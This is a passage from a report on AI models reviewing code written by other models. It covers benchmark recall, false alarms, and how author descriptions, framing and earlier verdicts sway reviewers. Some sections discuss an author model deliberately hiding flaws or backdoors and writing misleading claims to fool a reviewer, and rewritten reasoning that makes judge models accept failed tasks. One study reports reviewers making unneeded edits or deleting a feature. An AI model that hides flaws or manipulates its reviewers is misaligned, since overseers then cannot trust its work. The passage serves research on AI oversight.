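These pass rates do not measure recall, because the reviewer replaced the code and did not have to report what was wrong with it. If q is the share of drafts that are right, b the share of right drafts that the reviewer breaks, and f the share of wrong drafts that it fixes, then

pass rate after review = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)f

When Claude reviews GPT-5.5's drafts, the pass rate after review is 0.716 × 0.94 + 0.284 × 0.79, or about 0.897. Review raises the pass rate only if f/b is greater than q/(1 − q), where q is the share of drafts that are right before review, f is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer fixes, and b is the share of right drafts it breaks. For GPT-5.5's drafts, the required ratio was 2.5. For Claude's drafts it was 10.6, and GPT-5.5's ratio as the reviewer was about 2.4. A reviewer that rewrites code can therefore lower the pass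 rate because the author is good, even if it fixes a fair share of the mistakes.

The weaker author also made more mistakes, so review would have helped more even if those mistakes had been no easier to fix. Claude fixed 30% of its own failing drafts. If it had fixed the same share of GPT-5.5's and still broken 5 passing ones, the gain would have been about 4 points. The other 14 points of the actual gain came from Claude's higher success rate on GPT-5.5's failing drafts.

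A reviewer can produce a correct rewrite without finding the draft's flaw, because a model that can solve the problem may ignore the draft and write its own solution. Claude scored 89.7% as a reviewer, close to the 91.4% it scored with no draft, so the pass rates can't rule this out. Xiang and colleagues saw Claude make small repairs in the drafts they inspected, but they did not count how often it rewrote from scratch.

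Rewriting can also conceal false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, small models proposed 406 edits to programs that were labeled correct. The program still passed its tests after 335 of these edits, so counting broken programs would have missed most of the false alarms. The other 71 edits (17.5%) produced programs that failed the tests or did not run. When a reviewer only reports problems, the author model or a test can still reject a bad finding. Xiang and colleagues' reviewers had no such check and were told to write a full program every time. The researchers suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any change.

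Finding and fixing bugs do seem to go together when the program is short. When the small models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanation identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time, as judged by another model, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. A verdict without an explanation is less informative, because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will score well on bugs it hasn't understood. Mahmud checked the reasons behind 1,309 correct verdicts of "buggy" and found that 94% named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%.

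The distinction matters more if the author might plant flaws on purpose. A rewrite could remove a hidden backdoor by accident, which would make that one change safe. But the team wouldn't learn about the backdoor and would go on using the same author model.

### The earlier result on self-repair

In an older study, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) separated explaining a failure from repairing it. They had a model write a program and ran it against tests. If it failed, a feedback model read the program and the error message and explained what was wrong, and the model that wrote the program then tried to repair it. This setup is closer to ordinary code review than one in which the reviewer replaces the draft.

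When one model both wrote and reviewed the code, the gains were small and sometimes absent. They were measured against spending the same budget on fresh attempts, which is a fair comparison because a model may succeed just by trying again. GPT-4 beat that baseline by at most 8% on a set of difficult problems, and GPT-3.5 barely beat it.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each give feedback on code written by Code Llama, a small open-weight model, and had GPT-4 give feedback on code written by GPT-3.5. At every budget tested, each pairing did better than the author model did alone, whether it repaired its code using its own feedback or started again. The author model was the same within each comparison, so the improvement came from the quality of the feedback.

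Even GPT-4 often misdiagnosed the errors in its own programs. Sixteen programmers explained the errors in 40 programs that it had got wrong, and GPT-4 then attempted repairs using either their explanations or its own. It succeeded 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers' explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4's never did.

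Current models are far better at this, but the experiment still isolates one benefit of a stronger reviewer, which is that its explanations help a weaker author fix its own code. It doesn't measure whether the reviewer can tell that code is flawed, because every program given to the feedback model had already failed a test. Someone reviewing a pull request usually doesn't know in advance whether it contains a flaw.

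## How many bugs and vulnerabilities reviewers catch

Even small reviewer models missed only about 1% of the bugs in short programs. Changes to large projects are harder to review, partly because the evidence of a flaw may be in code that the change doesn't touch.

### A flaw that the diff doesn't show

Wasmtime is a program that runs code in the WebAssembly format and isolates it from the rest of the machine. WebAssembly code stores references, for example to functions, in numbered tables. The `table.fill` instruction writes one value into a range of a table's entries. The tables can be numbered by counting all of them, starting with those the code imports, or by counting only those the code defines itself.

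An old change made the function behind `table.fill` expect the second numbering, but Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers, kept sending the first. Suppose that some code imports one table and defines two more, A and B:

| Table | Number Winch sends | Number the function expects |
|---|---|---|
| Imported table | 0 | Not counted |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

A request to fill A arrives as 1, so the function fills B. A request to fill B arrives as 2, which matches no table, and the program hosting Wasmtime crashes. NIST's *CVE-2026-34946 Detail*, the official US record of the vulnerability, lists both effects and traces them to a refactoring (a reorganization of existing code) in which developers forgot to update Winch.

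The diff can look correct on its own. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to look up what calls the changed function, open Winch's code and notice that the two sides number the tables differently. A warning that the table number might be out of range would point to the right place, but the author would probably respond by adding a range check. That would stop the crash, but the code would still fill B instead of A.

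### Vulnerabilities in real changes

The Wasmtime flaw is one of 265 cases in SecPRBench, the benchmark Yang, Yang and colleagues used for their results on security review. Each case is a real change to one of nine widely used projects written in C, C++ or Rust, such as Firefox, OpenSSL and curl. The change introduced a vulnerability in all but seven cases, where it was a repair that failed to remove one. The reviewer receives the diff, the commit message and the repository, but has no access to the version history or the web. It is told that it is doing a security review, but not what the flaw is.

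Earlier benchmarks mostly created their flawed changes by undoing a later fix, which makes the flaws easier to catch because the diff centres on the flawed lines. A real change also includes the developer's other edits. The median change in SecPRBench alters 173 lines in 4 files.

It is easy to blame the wrong change for an old bug, so Yang, Yang and colleagues checked each case. For most cases, they ran an input that triggers the bug on three versions of the program: before the change, after it, and after it with the later repair added. This test confirmed a case if only the second version failed. Mechanical checks, mainly this one, confirmed 217 cases. People judged the other 48, including timing errors between parallel threads, which may not show up in a test run.

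Claude Opus 5.5 graded the reviews. A finding counted only if it explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates. Opus 5.5 was also one of the eight reviewers, but switching to an older grader changed the verdict on only seven of the 265 reviews Opus 5.5 wrote.

| Reviewer model | Recall | Misses with the wrong explanation in the right file | Misses with no finding |
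|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 78.1% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 76.2% | 61.9% | 22.2% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 74.7% | 92.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 84.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 59.2% | 75.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 55.8% | 53.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 55.5% | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | 32.5% | 61.5% | 29.1% |

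The differences among the top four are not statistically significant. Public records of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, which could inflate recall. The five models that could be tested showed no clear difference in recall between flaws fixed before their training data ended and flaws fixed afterward.

The stronger models' lead is much larger on hard-to-find flaws than on easy ones, which the averages don't show. For each model, Yang, Yang and colleagues sorted the flaws by how many of the other seven models found them. On easy flaws, which six or seven others found, every model except MiniMax M3 caught at least 90%. On contested flaws, which only one to three others found, the top four caught 48% to 57%, the next three 10% to 19%, and MiniMax M3 5%. A team that compares two reviewers on well-known, easy bugs could therefore see almost no difference and wrongly conclude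 that the cheaper one is just as good.

Newer models miss fewer flaws. GPT-6 Sol found 58 that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

Combining reviewers helps less than the individual scores suggest. The eight models together found 242 of the 265 flaws, only one more than the top four together. If their misses were independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates, about 0.0002, and they would be expected to miss about 0.05 flaws in total. They missed 23. Some flaws may be very hard to find, the grading criteria for some may be too strict, and the models may share blind spots from similar training. The results don't show which of these explanations apply.

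### Right file, wrong explanation

In 68% of misses, the reviewer reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. Reviewers rarely failed to open the right file, which is unsurprising because the diff nearly always included it.

In one example, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left part of a request pointing to memory that the program frees when it closes the connection. Using memory after freeing it can crash a program or make it vulnerable to attack. All eight reviewers reported a problem in that file, but four described a memory leak, where the program never frees the memory, and the three GPT models described a logic bug. The usual fix for a leak is to free the memory, which could make this flaw worse.

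The models caught 73.1% of memory errors on average, but only 51.5% of logic errors, where the program does the wrong thing without misusing memory. Part of this difference may be because about a third of the logic errors were in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, where recall was lowest. Recall also fell when a reviewer had to connect code in several places, from 69.6% when one file was enough to explain the flaw to 38.5% when five or more were needed.

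OpenAI's security harness lowered recall. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 31 flaws with it that it had found in the ordinary harness, and found only nine that it had previously missed. In 21 of the 31 cases, it reported nothing at all.

Anthropic's harness raised Opus 5.5's recall. With it, the model found all ten concurrency flaws (those involving parallel threads) and six of the flaws that no model had found in an ordinary review. It also produced 8.4 findings per review instead of 2.5, and the reports that included those six flaws had 14 to 32 each. The harness seems to have caught more flaws by listing more possibilities, so someone has to check a longer list to benefit.

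### Ordinary bugs, before and after merging

Security flaws are a small part of what a reviewer is supposed to catch. Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench from bugs of all kinds, with 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at one large company. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half the bug was missed and fixed later. The AI reviewer isn't told that there is a bug, and it gets credit only if the bug is among its first five findings. Three models vote on whether a finding matches the known bug.

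The best recall rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more useful to a team that already has careful human review, because it measures what the AI reviewer would add.

Results were similar for Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. Its developers report that Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent kernel commits. All of those bugs had passed human review.

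The models performed up to 25.5% worse on the private codebases. These codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects, and the models can't have seen them in training. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, and that difference explains about a fifth of the performance gap. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that much of the rest arises because a reviewer has to work out how the company's own systems work from the code each time. A team with a large private codebase is therefore likely to have a lower catch rate than the headline figure.

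### What makes a bug harder to catch

Yang, He and colleagues estimated how each property of a change affects the odds of catching its bug while holding the others constant. The odds are the probability of a catch divided by the probability of a miss. An odds ratio says how much the odds are multiplied when a property changes:

| Property | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Larger diff (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) | 0.59 |
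| Each additional type of change, such as tests or configuration | 0.80 |
| Change that is itself a bug fix, compared with a new feature | 0.52 |
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.62 |
| High-severity bug | 1.91 |

If a bug has a 70% chance of being caught, the odds of catching it are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. In a diff one standard deviation larger, those odds are multiplied by 0.59 and fall to about 1.38, or a 58% chance. If a bug isn't visible in the diff and has a 50% chance of being caught, making it visible would raise that chance to 72%.

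These are associations, and large changes may differ from small ones in ways the statistical model leaves out. Still, the result gives teams an easy way to help the reviewer: have the author model submit several small pull requests instead of one large one. Splitting won't help much with a flaw like Wasmtime's, where the change may be small and the problem is in another file. Total repository size had no significant effect once diff size was taken into account.

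The result for bug fixes is less obvious. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that a reviewer focuses more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. In a few cases, the models also accepted a false claim in the pull request description or a code comment.

As in SecPRBench, most failures were failures of diagnosis. In reviews by six large models, the reviewer opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time, reported something about that file 80.2% of the time, and identified the bug 56.2% of the time. So in about 24% of reviews, or roughly 55% of all misses, the reviewer reported on the right file but missed the bug. The two benchmarks used different projects, graders and kinds of flaws, so their agreement on this point is fairly strong evidence.

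### What prompts and reasoning effort add

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, raised its catch rate from 36% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 57% at its highest. It already caught about 56% at the very high setting that Yang, He and colleagues chose for their main comparison, so raising effort to the maximum added very little. It was still 16 percentage points behind Opus 5. Extra effort can partly make up for a difference in model strength, but here a large gap remained.

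Changing the prompt also helped reviewers catch more bugs. Yang, He and colleagues replaced GitHub's standard review prompt, which limits the model to reporting important problems, with one that requests a comprehensive list ranked by severity. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, by 5.8 percentage points. It also reported 60% to 75% more findings, but it ranked them well enough that more of the real bugs appeared in the first five.

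Combining five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its recall by a similar 4.7 points, but cost over five times as much. Opus 5 gained nothing from the new prompt, perhaps because its training had already made it thorough. A prompt that helps one model can be useless for the next, so a team that changes its reviewer model should retest its old prompts.

### Why another benchmark finds only a third

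*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower catch rates. The best systems in the paper found about 33% of known defects, and Google's commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The 174 test cases come from 11 open-source Python projects, and each has a single known bug.

The models account for a large part of the difference. The strongest model in CR-Bench-v2 was GPT-5.2, which is much older than Opus 5, and the reviewers saw only the pull request, with no tools to search the repository or run code. One model, GPT-5-mini, appears in both benchmarks:

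| Test | Reviewer | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2, one pass | GPT-5-mini | 23.4% |
| CR-Bench-v2, with repeated self-criticism | GPT-5-mini | 33.7% |
| CRBugBench, bugs that escaped review | GPT-5-mini | 33.4% |
| CRBugBench, bugs that escaped review | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| CRBugBench, all open-source bugs | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% |

The two benchmarks give almost the same results when they use the same model and only bugs that had escaped into the main codebase. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Opus 5 adds about 31 points, and including the easier bugs that people caught before merging adds another 8. The close match is partly luck, because the benchmarks differ in programming languages, tools and scoring. But it suggests that the one-third figure mainly reflects older models, and it would be wrong to cite it as the limit of current reviewers.

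Some of the remaining difference may come from how the benchmarks choose the change to review. Pereira and colleagues traced each bug to the pull request that last touched the repaired lines, but did not run the code to confirm that this pull request had introduced the bug. If it hadn't, the change did not contain the bug the reviewer was supposed to find. Yang, He and colleagues had a model check such links, then inspected 40 cases by hand and found 37 valid.

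Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Pereira and colleagues gave the same reviews to three grading models. GPT-5-mini's best recall was 28.2% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded it and 37.4% when GPT-5.4 did. The grades differed far more on whether its comments were useful: GPT-5.4 accepted 97.5% of them, while DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted 41.7%. People also find comments hard to judge. When three experienced developers labeled 60 comments, pairs agreed on only 48% to 75% of them. Comparisons between two reviewers are much more reliable if the same model grades both.

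Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a catch. On the open-source bugs in CRBugBench, Opus 5's recall is about 42% if only the first finding counts, 72% with five findings and 77% with ten. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a separate agent must be able to repair the code using only the review. Together, all the reviewers tested passed about 40% of the tasks. In one case, a reviewer correctly warned that a text field was too short but suggested a slightly longer one, when the solution was to remove the limit. A grading model counted that as a catch, but the revised code failed the test.

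### Blocking a bad change is not diagnosing it

A reviewer can block a bad change for the wrong reason, and the flaw may then survive the next revision. Many teams nonetheless care most about whether the reviewer blocks the change.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe a change to an automation platform that lets users resume a paused task by sending its identifier. The code that looks up the task, which the change did not touch, never checks which project the task belongs to. A user who knows the identifier of a task in somebody else's project can therefore resume it, read its saved conversation and answer a request for human approval. CodeRabbit's reviewer blocked the change, but only reported a problem with how the user's browser displays a secret, and fixing that would leave the other project's tasks exposed.

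Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit on 31 vulnerable pull requests. It blocked 24 but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. Twelve of the 31 involved previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and CodeRabbit blocked ten of these and identified the flaw in four. The researchers also tested their own reviewer, PRGuard, which first proposes a vulnerability and then looks for evidence in the repository. Using a DeepSeek model, PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 and identified the vulnerability in 22. The comparison may favour PRGuard because it had originally found the twelve unknown flaws, though with a different model.

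Most of CodeRabbit's wrong explanations involved vulnerabilities where the code failed to check something. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of these 14 changes but identified only 3 of the flaws. There is no faulty line to point to in these cases, so the reviewer has to realize that a check is missing, often by comparing similar code elsewhere. CodeRabbit also identified none of the seven flaws that required evidence from files outside the change, compared with 16 of the other 24.

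Access to the whole repository did not solve this. Chen and colleagues had an OpenAI Codex agent review each of three changes twice. The evidence of each vulnerability was in similar code elsewhere in the repository. Four of the six reviews blocked the change, but none identified the vulnerability. Three changes are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the failures are consistent with the results of both larger benchmarks.

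A wrong explanation matters even more if the reviewer sends its findings back to the author model. If the author fixes only the problem the reviewer described, the reviewer may approve the revised change with the real vulnerability still in it. A weak author is unlikely to notice that the explanation was wrong. It would be safer to require an input or test that exposes the flaw, rerun it after the repair, and merge only if the failure is gone.

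Scoring a reviewer by whether it points to the right place can be badly misleading. Yang, Yang and colleagues also gave their reviewers the same changes with the vulnerabilities already repaired. If any report on a file involved in the original flaw had counted as a catch, the reviewers would have been credited with catching the flaw in 74.9% of the repaired changes. They correctly explained the flaw in only 63.3% of the changes that did contain it.

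### Accidental flaws and deliberate ones

Nearly all of these flaws began as accidents, and people probably wrote most of the code, since many of the changes are several years old. Chen and colleagues call their vulnerable changes "malicious", but they made many of them by removing part of a real security fix, and nobody tried to disguise the result. The catch rates therefore don't apply to code written by a weak agent or by an author that hides flaws on purpose.

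It is uncertain whether a reviewer catches a larger or smaller share of the bugs in a weak agent's code than in human code. The agent's cruder mistakes should be easier to catch, but OpenAI's reviewer found a smaller share of the known issues in code from OpenAI's coding agent than in human code. A team could get a better estimate by collecting bugs that its own author model has introduced and testing the reviewer on them.

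An author that hides a flaw on purpose would avoid the kinds that are easy to catch. It might spread a logic error over several files, or leave out a check that a reviewer would miss only by comparing the change with other code. The top four models in SecPRBench caught about 75% of all flaws but only about half of the contested ones. Even half may be too high an estimate for deliberate flaws, because the author could also write a misleading description of the change. SecPRBench also contains only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure recall on flaws that have stayed hidden.

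### When most changes are sound

Suppose that a team reviews 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain an accidental vulnerability. The reviewer has a recall of 75%, about the same as the leading models in SecPRBench, and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 15 vulnerabilities and misses 5. It also raises 98 false alarms, so only 13% of the 113 changes it flags are vulnerable. The review is still useful because only 0.6% of the changes it lets through are vulnerable, compared with 2% of all changes before review.

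Higher recall would barely reduce false alarms per catch. At 85% recall, the reviewer would catch 17 vulnerabilities and still raise 98 false alarms. If it kept its 75% recall but flagged only 1% of sound changes, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and 60% of the flagged changes would be vulnerable. For a team whose code has few flaws, reducing false alarms can save far more work than catching a few more vulnerabilities, and it can help people keep taking the alarms seriously.

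The 10% false alarm rate is plausible but uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested PRGuard on 50 changes that included the complete security fix, and it wrongly blocked five with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. Five out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%, which would mean about 30 to 215 false alarms on the team's 980 sound changes. The 75% recall also comes from a different reviewer, and one reviewer might not achieve both rates.

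SecPRBench's main review prompt asked for every plausible security failure, and Opus 5.5 reported at least one on 85% of the repaired changes. Some of those findings may be real, because a repaired change can contain other flaws. But a gate that blocked every change with a finding would stop most of the repaired changes.

False alarm rates can be even higher when a model has to fix what it finds. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) instructed three Claude models to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% and deleted the feature in the other 20%. When the same models had a separate checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time. Five pull requests is a tiny sample, but the results suggest that a reviewer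 needs a clear way to conclude that nothing is wrong.

Teams also need to know whether a reported precision figure is per review or per comment. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs for Sashiko, and Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. Suppose ten reviews contain five comments each, and six of the reviews have exactly one correct comment while the other four have none. The hit rate is 60% per review, but only 6 of the 50 comments that a developer has to check, or 12%, are correct.

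## How author claims and earlier verdicts sway the reviewer

Text that has no effect on what the code does can still change the reviewer model's verdict. Along with the code in a pull request, the reviewer may read the author's description of the change, code comments, the author's name, the results of earlier scans, and the reasoning that the author model wrote down while it worked. The wording of the reviewer's own instructions can also change the verdict, even when the task is the same.

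### The halo effect, framing and anchoring

Psychologists described all three effects in people long before anyone tested them in language models. The invented functions below each contain a flaw.

The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of someone spread to unrelated judgments.

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

For example, a function divides by zero when a book has no ratings. A reviewer might flag the bug if a new hire wrote the function, but approve the same code if the team's senior security engineer wrote it.

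Framing is the effect of wording on a judgment when the facts stay the same.

```python
def reset_code():
    return str(random.randint(0, 999999))
```

A function might create a password reset code with a generator that an attacker may be able to predict. The reviewer may look for signs of compliance if the team asks it to confirm that the function follows security guidelines, but it is more likely to question the generator if asked to find violations.

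Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgment to shift toward an earlier claim or verdict. In a classic experiment, people who first saw the random number 65 guessed that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while people who saw 10 guessed 25%.

```python
def read_cover(name):
    return open("/covers/" + name).read()
```

If a code change lets users open files in a covers folder by name, a user who enters `../settings` may be able to read a file outside that folder. A reviewer may overlook this flaw after reading that the code passed a security scan.

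### The same code in different contexts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models to label pieces of code as safe or vulnerable. They kept the code fixed and changed only a sentence or two of context. The test set had 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each with a harmless counterpart, and 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Java and Python. Each effect had two versions:

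| Effect | Reassuring context | Alarming context |
|---|---|---|
| Halo, security | Author is a principal security engineer | Author is a newly hired junior developer |
| Halo, efficiency | Author has thousands of merged patches | Author is new and had an inefficient patch rejected |
| Framing, consequences | Recognizing safe code avoids delays | Missing vulnerable code can cause a breach |
| Framing, task | Verify that the code follows guidelines | Identify violations of guidelines |
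| Anchoring, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable |
| Anchoring, implicit | The code passed security checks | The code did not pass |

The researchers also measured each model's recall with a neutral prompt, and calculated susceptibility as

susceptibility = |recall in alarming context − recall in reassuring context| / recall with neutral prompt

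Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 73.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions with the neutral prompt, 61.2% when told that an analysis had marked the code safe, and 89.2% when told that the analysis had marked it vulnerable. Susceptibility is the difference between the last two rates divided by the neutral rate, which here is 28/73.1, or 38%. Averaged over models, languages and versions, susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect.

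These averages are not the share of verdicts that changed. Dividing by neutral recall makes a model that catches little look more susceptible. In the security version of the halo test, DeepSeek V3.1 had a smaller gap than Mistral Small 3 (17 points against 24), but its susceptibility was higher (52% against 29%) because its neutral recall was low. The measure can also hide changes that cancel out. When the security engineer was named instead of the junior developer, Claude missed 12 vulnerabilities it had Caught before and caught 15 it had missed, so 27 verdicts changed but the net difference was only 3 of 435.

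Framing had the most consistent effect. All eight models caught more vulnerabilities with the alarming wording, in every language. In C and C++, mentioning the benefit of avoiding delays lowered recall by 25 points on average, while warning of a breach barely changed it. Asking the models to find violations raised recall by 16 points, and asking them to check compliance lowered it by 3.5. Teams write these instructions themselves, so a well-meant request not to hold up development could make the reviewer miss many vulnerabilities it would otherwise catch.

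An explicit "safe" verdict changed recall by an average of 11 points across five models, compared with 4 points for a report that the code had passed its checks. The smaller effect of the passed checks fits the earlier experiment in which telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

In four of the open-weight models, naming the security engineer as the author lowered recall by 7 to 17 points, while naming the junior developer raised it by at most 7. A weaker author model probably resembles the junior developer more than the engineer, so naming it might make a reviewer more suspicious. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test this. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that revealing which model wrote an answer shifted the scores other models gave it, but the answers were to general questions rather than coding tasks.

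### Models that react the opposite way

GPT-5.2 caught more vulnerabilities when told that the author was a security expert, and fewer when told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 was also less likely to report a vulnerability when an explicit verdict called the code vulnerable than when it called the code safe, but it was more likely to report one after failed checks than after passed checks.

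Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the expert's name made GPT-5.2 analyse the code more carefully, though they leave open why models reacted to it in opposite ways. GPT-5.2's explanations don't fit this suggestion well. It flagged nine vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to an expert, and it correctly identified the vulnerability in just two of them. In one case, the code crashed if a file contained duplicate names, but the model reported a memory problem that didn't exist. The name may simply have made it more likely to flag code. A team can't assume that hiding or adding an expert's name will shift every reviewer's verdicts in the same direction.

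### Which flaws and which reviewers

Context had the most influence on flaws that require reasoning. Shahriar and colleagues separated these from flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. The average halo gap was 17.0 points for reasoning flaws and 8.6 for recognizable ones. The anchoring gaps were 16.8 and 10.5. Division by zero had the largest halo gap, at 24 points, and freeing memory twice had the smallest, at 5. Some of the 14 flaw classes had few examples, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

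The likely reason is that a reviewer is less sure about flaws that require reasoning, so a small push is enough to change its verdict. However, the sentence about avoiding delays lowered recall about equally for recognizable flaws and for those that require reasoning.

A more capable reviewer may be harder to sway. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) told six models that vulnerable code was free of a specific type of vulnerability. Detection fell by 60 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a statistically insignificant 7 for Claude Opus 4.5. This is encouraging for using a strong reviewer, but Haiku was also the oldest of the three, so the difference could be due to age rather than size. All the models in both studies are older than the best reviewers now available.

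### A lower threshold, not better judgment

Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer tells flawed code from sound code from how readily it flags either. Suppose that a reviewer gives each function a suspicion score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. In an invented example, four flawed functions score 4, 6, 7 and 9, and four sound ones score 2, 3, 5 and 8:

| Context | Threshold | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Precision |
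|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 67% |
| Neutral | 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 60% |
| Alarming | 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 57% |

The reviewer finds every flaw when given the alarming context, but only because it flags functions at a lower level of suspicion. The scores haven't changed, so it is no better at telling flawed functions from sound ones.

Shahriar and colleagues found the same pattern. Across 48 comparisons on the C and C++ functions, the false alarm rate changed by about one point for each one-point change in recall. Precision mostly stayed between 49% and 55%. The context raised recall by more than it raised false alarms in only 14 comparisons, all with open-weight models.

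The usual measure of how well a reviewer separates the two kinds of code is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell them apart at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in the explicit anchoring test give these values:

| Earlier verdict | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
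| Safe | 61.2% | 51.3% | 54% | 0.25 |
| None | 73.1% | 63.5% | 54% | 0.27 |
| Vulnerable | 89.2% | 83.7% | 52% | 0.26 |

The earlier verdict changed how often Claude flagged code, but d′ hardly moved.

Even with the neutral prompt, the models could barely distinguish vulnerable functions from their harmless counterparts. Llama 4, for example, flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable ones and 90.8% of the harmless ones. When a reviewer can't tell two groups apart, changing its threshold for flagging code moves both rates together and leaves precision near 50%. The study therefore shows that context didn't give these models an ability they lacked. It is weaker evidence about how context affects a reviewer that already judges code well.

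*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used programming-contest solutions, which models judge more accurately. Adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rejection rate from 80.7% to 65.3% for wrong programs and from 35.8% to 17.2% for correct ones. These rates give a d′ of 1.23 without the comment and 1.34 with it. For GPT-4o, the values are 1.36 and 1.44. The comment again seems to have moved the threshold for rejecting code, although both models are now old.

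Claude's precision rose from 69% to 79% because the comment removed a larger share of its false alarms than of its correct detections. A team that tracked only precision would think the comment had improved the review, even though nearly twice as many wrong programs got through.

### Why the reviewer still needs to know the intent

The obvious response is to show the reviewer nothing but code. But some changes are right or wrong only in relation to what somebody wanted. For example, a library system might receive this change:

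```diff
- MAX_LOANS = 5
+ MAX_LOANS = 50
```

From the code alone, the reviewer can't tell whether a limit is higher because the library now allows more or because the author model typed an extra zero. *LAURA* (2025) gives reviewers the pull request's title and body because they help explain why the code changed.

Now suppose the library asked for a limit of 15, but the author model misread the request, set the limit to 50 and wrote "Raises the loan limit to 50, as requested". The description matches the code, which makes the mistake harder to catch. A description can state a purpose that the reviewer couldn't have guessed and also make a claim that the reviewer ought to check.

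The author's stated reasoning can also sway the reviewer. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only an agent's stated reasoning made judge models accept more failed web tasks as successful, and that warning them not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect without removing it.

Nearly all the flaws in these experiments were accidental, and Shahriar and colleagues used the same sentences for every function. An author that hid a flaw on purpose could choose the claims that worked best on a particular reviewer, so the effect could be larger than these averages.

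### A fresh session

A model reviewing code in a fresh session can't see the conversation in which it wrote or previously reviewed that code. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session.

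The evidence is fragile. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records looked unreliable. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead statistically significant. The remaining records for these reviews can't be fully verified either. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers that could see earlier conclusions only agreed with them.

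When the author and reviewer are different models, the first review normally starts in a separate session anyway. A fresh session is more useful after the author revises the change, because the reviewer would otherwise see its own earlier verdict. The team can compare the new findings with the old ones afterward to catch unresolved problems that the new review missed.

### A first pass without the description

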